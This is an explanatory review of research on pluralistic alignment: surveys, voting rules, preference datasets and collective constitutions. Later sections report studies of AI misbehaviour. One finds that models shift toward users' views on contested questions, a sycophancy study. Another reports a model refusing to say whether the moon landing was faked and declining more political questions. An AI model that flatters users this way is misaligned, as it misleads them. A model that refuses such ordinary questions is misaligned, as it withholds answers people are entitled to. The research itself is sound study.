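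They also collected more than 90 tasks, most with many acceptable answers, held some back for testing, and trained the pretrained models on the rest. A training example might describe a survey and then list one person's answers, and the model learns to predict each answer in turn. At first the model has only the description, so its best prediction is the distribution of answers in the population. After a few answers, it can adjust its predictions to that person.

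On datasets left out of training, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the pretrained model in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage that ordinary alignment does. On global opinion questions, Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) was 0.094 after pretraining, 0.270 after ordinary alignment and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. The method barely improved Gemma's predictions about individuals. Gemma correctly predicted 42.6 per cent of people's answers to the World Values Survey after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1 per cent after pretraining.

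The resulting models generally did worse than ordinary aligned models on standard capability tests, and they often failed to follow instructions such as answering in five words. They are more promising as survey simulators than as assistants. All three were fairly small, at 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the paper leaves larger models to future work.

### Asking for more views, and training for them

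The simplest way to get more perspectives from a model is to ask for them. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a more elaborate method, Modular Pluralism, on a large collection of health questions and dilemmas. In Modular Pluralism, six small models trained on different bodies of opinion each comment on a question, and a main model summarises their comments. An automated system measured what share of the relevant values each answer covered.

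Prompting for pluralism beat Modular Pluralism on all eight aligned models. ChatGPT covered 27 per cent of the values with no special instruction, 32 per cent when prompted for pluralism and 18 per cent with Modular Pluralism. The size of the gap is doubtful because the scoring favoured answers with more sentences, and ChatGPT's prompted answers averaged about twelve sentences, compared with about five for its Modular Pluralism answers. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of answers rated Modular Pluralism more favourably than GPT-4 did, but it had no clear lead with them either.

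Covering more perspectives does not always make advice better. For the dataset situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the prompted answer mentions cultural and religious taboos, while the Modular Pluralism answer recommends professional medical advice. Shetty and colleagues credit the prompted answer with covering more perspectives, but someone with one kidney needs the medical advice more.

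Reinforcement learning can achieve more than prompting, at least for small models. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded models mainly for covering a reference list of perspectives on each situation. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a similarity model pairs each perspective in an answer with at most one on the list, so that the model isn't rewarded twice for paraphrasing the same view. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

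A smaller reward encourages the model to make the perspectives within an answer differ from one another. When the researchers removed this reward, the answers kept getting longer as the model padded them to pick up more matches. When they made it as large as the coverage reward, coverage fell sharply.

On test situations from the same dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27.3 out of 100 for coverage when prompted for several perspectives, and 47.2 after training without such a prompt. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when prompted. But the trained model had been trained on lists of the same kind, which another language model wrote and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. On that benchmark, training raised Qwen3's score from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. Fu and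 colleagues only prompted GPT-5.4, so their results do not show whether the training would help a model of that size.

These experiments mostly measure coverage, the share of the reference views that an answer includes. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should also measure validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually support. The training reward does not penalize inventing a distinct view that nobody holds. Automated judges may also miss invented views, because *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that leading models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains.

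A centrist answer does not necessarily cover the range of views on a question. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between a model's Overton score and its political neutrality.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Developers can also preserve disagreement earlier, when they prepare ratings for training. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They collected 27,375 ratings on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in roughly 85 per cent of cases.

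The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version, using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs. The changes in toxicity, relative to the untrained models, were:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
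| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging performed about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces the raters' views to a single number, so the experiment is better evidence against majority voting than for preserving disagreement. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, so there is no majority, and majority voting did little better here than relying on one rater. The poor result for unanimous ratings may reflect a lack of data, since only about one response in seven had them.

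Whose ratings the models learned from affected toxicity less than how those ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. All seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in leading commercial models is unknown. A model can also become more polite while still expressing only one outlook, so lower toxicity does not show that a model is pluralistic.

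### A simulated jury

The experiments above don't use voting, but Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a small version of an idea sketched by Conitzer and colleagues, in which each request is settled by an election. The voters, or jurors, are simple reward models, each with six weights (for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Every candidate response has a score on each of these, and a juror ranks the responses by their weighted totals. As society's values change, a developer can add jurors by estimating the six weights for each new person, without retraining the language model.

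To imitate changing values, Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Most of the sixteenth-century jurors, for instance, gave high weights to authority and purity and a negative weight to equality. Juries of 30 chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and compared four voting rules: Borda, instant runoff, plurality (which elects the response with the most first places) and Copeland (which counts head-to-head wins).

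The four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often selected the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland most often selected the twentieth-century jury's. A likely reason is that the sixteenth-century jurors largely agreed on which answer to rank first, while the twentieth-century favourite was an acceptable compromise for more of the jury.

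The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. When mixed juries voted on marriage by instant runoff, the response that won most often did so in only 41 per cent of draws.

Freedman chose the jurors' typical weights and the questions, which were meant to divide the centuries. The simulation shows that the voting rule can matter a great deal to a divided jury, but not how often it would matter with real annotators. Freedman also notes that the experiment is too small for general conclusions. The fitted jurors ordered between 86 and 91 per cent of response pairs as the simulated people would, but those people judged responses by exactly the six values in the model, and real people may care about other things.

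## What studies of people show, and whether preferences are the right thing to collect

Most of the experiments in the previous section relied on AI judges, simulated jurors or fairly small groups of raters. Two larger studies asked people in many countries which chatbot answers they preferred. The results of both varied with who took part and which answers they had to choose between.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

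For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through an online work platform. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then had about six conversations with models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

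No model suited everybody. Among participants chosen to match the American census, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of being rated highest when shown with three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

The ranking of models also varied with the participants and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well on controversial subjects but poorly in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of the regional differences are probably due to chance, since the top ten also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 participants.

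Kirk and colleagues then let samples of participants choose one model for everybody. Samples of ten or twenty people were more likely than larger ones to pick a model that served the population badly. A sample of a hundred American men generally chose worse for the population than a representative sample of a hundred Americans. A hundred white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

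Because participants wrote their own messages, few prompts have ratings from more than one person, so the dataset can't support an election among responses. However, Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical questions, including one in which fourteen people, half of them religious, asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, so people weren't disagreeing only because they had asked about different things.

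The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and only the British and American subsamples roughly match a census. The models date from 2023 and were told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings themselves are of little use now.

### Community Alignment: disagreement inside countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each.

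Three of the four answers expressed different values. For most requests, they varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, with one answer at each end and one in the middle. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression values. The fourth answer was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

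People within each country differed widely, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the everyday requests explain the similarity, because national differences are large on World Values Survey questions about God, abortion and national pride. For ordinary chatbot use, then, a separate model for each country would leave most of this disagreement in place. Dividing people into smaller groups may not remove it either, since Wu and Bodhwani note that people with similar demographic backgrounds still differ. They think demographic labels can help define and check a study's population but shouldn't be used to infer what any member believes.

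The 21 language models in the study varied far less than the people. In English, nearly all gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers, a range that matched only 41 per cent of participants' scores. But the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time, Brazilians 45 per cent and Indians 35 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reasonably excluded these choices because the default usually gave participants a second secular or self-expressive option. The 41 per cent therefore describes the values people favoured among the hand-picked answers, and doesn't show that the other 59 per cent dislike what models normally write.

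The models' similarity is a problem for training because annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Developers usually draw several answers independently from one or more models. A set of four drawn this way from a single model contained a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent.

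To measure the effect, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour traditional answers, using direct preference optimisation on PRISM's prompts. When the training options were four independent answers from one model, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 56 per cent with PRISM's own answers, drawn from 21 models, and 81 per cent with the deliberately varied answers. An AI judge replaced the annotators and also scored the results, so the experiment shows what a method can learn from each set of options rather than what people want.

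Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can test voting rules on real disagreement. The annotators are less representative than the survey sample. They all needed some English, many people over 55 struggled with the software, and 69 per cent of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues also selected subsets that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. About 34 per cent of the American subset call themselves left-leaning and 15 per cent right-leaning, so a vote among its 350 members would be a poor guide to American opinion on a contested subject.

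### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked people for principles instead of comparisons. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an unscreened pilot had produced poor data.

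Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples, and participants contributed 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, 275 remained.

To choose among them, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. A statement's score is then the product of its support in every group:

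score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Suppose two groups are the same size. A statement with 90 per cent support in one and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.45. A statement with 68 per cent in both scores 0.46 and ranks higher, although its average support is lower, at 68 per cent against 70.

With two groups, this aggregation rule ranks statements by the geometric mean of the groups' support. It belongs to the family of welfare functions in the previous section, with opinion groups in place of jurors. Ranking by average support would reverse the order in the example. Multiplying also gives each group the same influence whatever its size. The paper lists 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, which adds up to more than 1,002, but one group was clearly much larger. With those numbers, a statement with 80 per cent support in the larger group and 50 per cent in the smaller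 has 69 per cent support overall. Swapping the two percentages lowers overall support to 61 per cent but leaves the score at 0.40.

The researchers also had to choose a cut-off. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the threshold at 0.723, which a statement could reach with just over 85 per cent support in both groups. The process therefore required much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of rule by the majority. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group would have failed, despite having about 82 per cent support overall.

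Such a demanding rule produces a constitution that avoids the hardest disagreements. Participants proposed one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither passed. Many of the 75 principles that did pass are hard to oppose, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Participants were seldom polarised, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that people broadly agree about chatbots, but some of the agreement must come from how general the statements are.

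About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally in mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

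The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think that the principles about impartiality made it decline more political questions. So a model can follow the public's principles yet resemble the public less, which would count as a failure only under distributional pluralism. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

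### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI sought public views on how its models should behave but kept the final decision for itself. It publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In early 2025 it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views on model behaviour with the Spec.

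LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent, among participants originally from more than 50 countries. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the company adopted some, deferred some and set others aside as wrong in principle or impractical. The changes included new guidance on political content.

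In Coyne's terms, these participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority to bind the company. OpenAI released the data, so outsiders can check which proposals a formal voting rule would have chosen. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

### Standards instead of preferences

These studies all treat people's stated preferences as a guide to how an AI should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching people's preferences is what makes an AI safe. It argues that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree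 on. For example, many students would rather get a finished essay than a hint, but a tutor who always gave them the essay would be a bad tutor, even if the students rated the tutor highly.

PRISM offers some support. The qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers, though Kirk and colleagues warn that the task's design might explain this. Participants also gave having a model share their values an average importance of 54 out of 100, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness.

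Negotiation still requires an aggregation rule. Someone must decide who has a stake and what happens when talks fail. If every party must consent, any one of them can veto a change and keep the existing standard. Otherwise, the parties need a way to overrule dissenters, which is a voting rule. Collective Constitutional AI shows how much such a rule matters even when people are choosing standards, though its participants only voted on one another's statements and never negotiated. Tan and colleagues give good reasons to change what people vote on, but those reasons don't solve the problem of combining the votes.

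### Conflicts within one person

Voting usually assumes that each voter knows what they want. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that one person may hold several conflicting priorities. They model a person as having a separate ranking for each priority and identify two ways forced comparisons fail.

Some priorities concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Someone might want a model to criticise all political parties equally harshly, but a comparison between two answers about one party can't show whether the model does so. Flanigan and Si proved that researchers can't detect the strongest priorities of this kind from such comparisons, even if they know that these priorities might exist.

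People may also be unable to decide. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or a thousand strangers. A person forced to answer may choose arbitrarily, and training will treat the choice as a slight preference. This complicates the earlier suggestion that developers can measure how strong a preference is by asking twice, because people who change their answer may be indifferent or may care intensely about both sides.

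The obvious remedy is to let people say they are torn. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. They also suggest asking people for their priorities directly. Developers can already do some of this with Community Alignment, where annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices. However, the simulations involve simple decisions with known features, and conflicts as severe as the trolley case are presumably rare when people compare texts such as wedding toasts.

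Voting on principles handles the first failure better than the second. A principle such as presenting all sides can apply to everything a model writes. But under the public constitution, the model should go along with questions "without filter" and also avoid promoting harmful ideologies. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts, and acknowledge that these trade-offs need much more human input.

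### Disagreement in conversation

A model might cover every reasonable view across all its conversations and still tell each user what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, think training on preferences encourages this, because raters tend to reward agreement. They want a model to admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out when a user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given a reason.

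In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100, both models shifted towards the user's view on contested questions and rarely gave principled reasons for changing their position. The test was small and newer models have replaced both, so the result may not describe current assistants.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregation is still necessary, and that someone must decide which reasons count as principled. Their point applies mainly to how developers collect feedback. If annotators rate single answers, a model that politely keeps its position may lose to one that gives in, whichever voting rule the developer uses.

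### Values to settle before the vote

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would remove some questions from the vote. They want developers to train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let models adapt to people's values only inside those limits. If most people in a country believe something false about vaccination rates, or regard bribery as normal, a model should not follow them. They also reject Tan and colleagues' remedy, because negotiators who hold such values could write them into the agreed standard.

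People might vote for some of these limits. The American public constitution calls for truthful, fact-based and law-abiding responses, and PRISM's participants rated factual accuracy among the most important qualities. Kazeev and Phan describe the limits as what people want on reflection, and attribute the problem to ratings given in the moment, when flattery is pleasant. That is a reason to ask people about principles before asking them to compare answers.

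Agreeing that a model should follow the law doesn't settle what it should do when the law requires it to mislead. Kazeev and Phan would let a model obey orders to leave information out if it discloses the omission where it can. One example is European rules that let people have search results about themselves removed. They would not let the model say something false. If a government requires it to, they say the developer must obey or leave the market.
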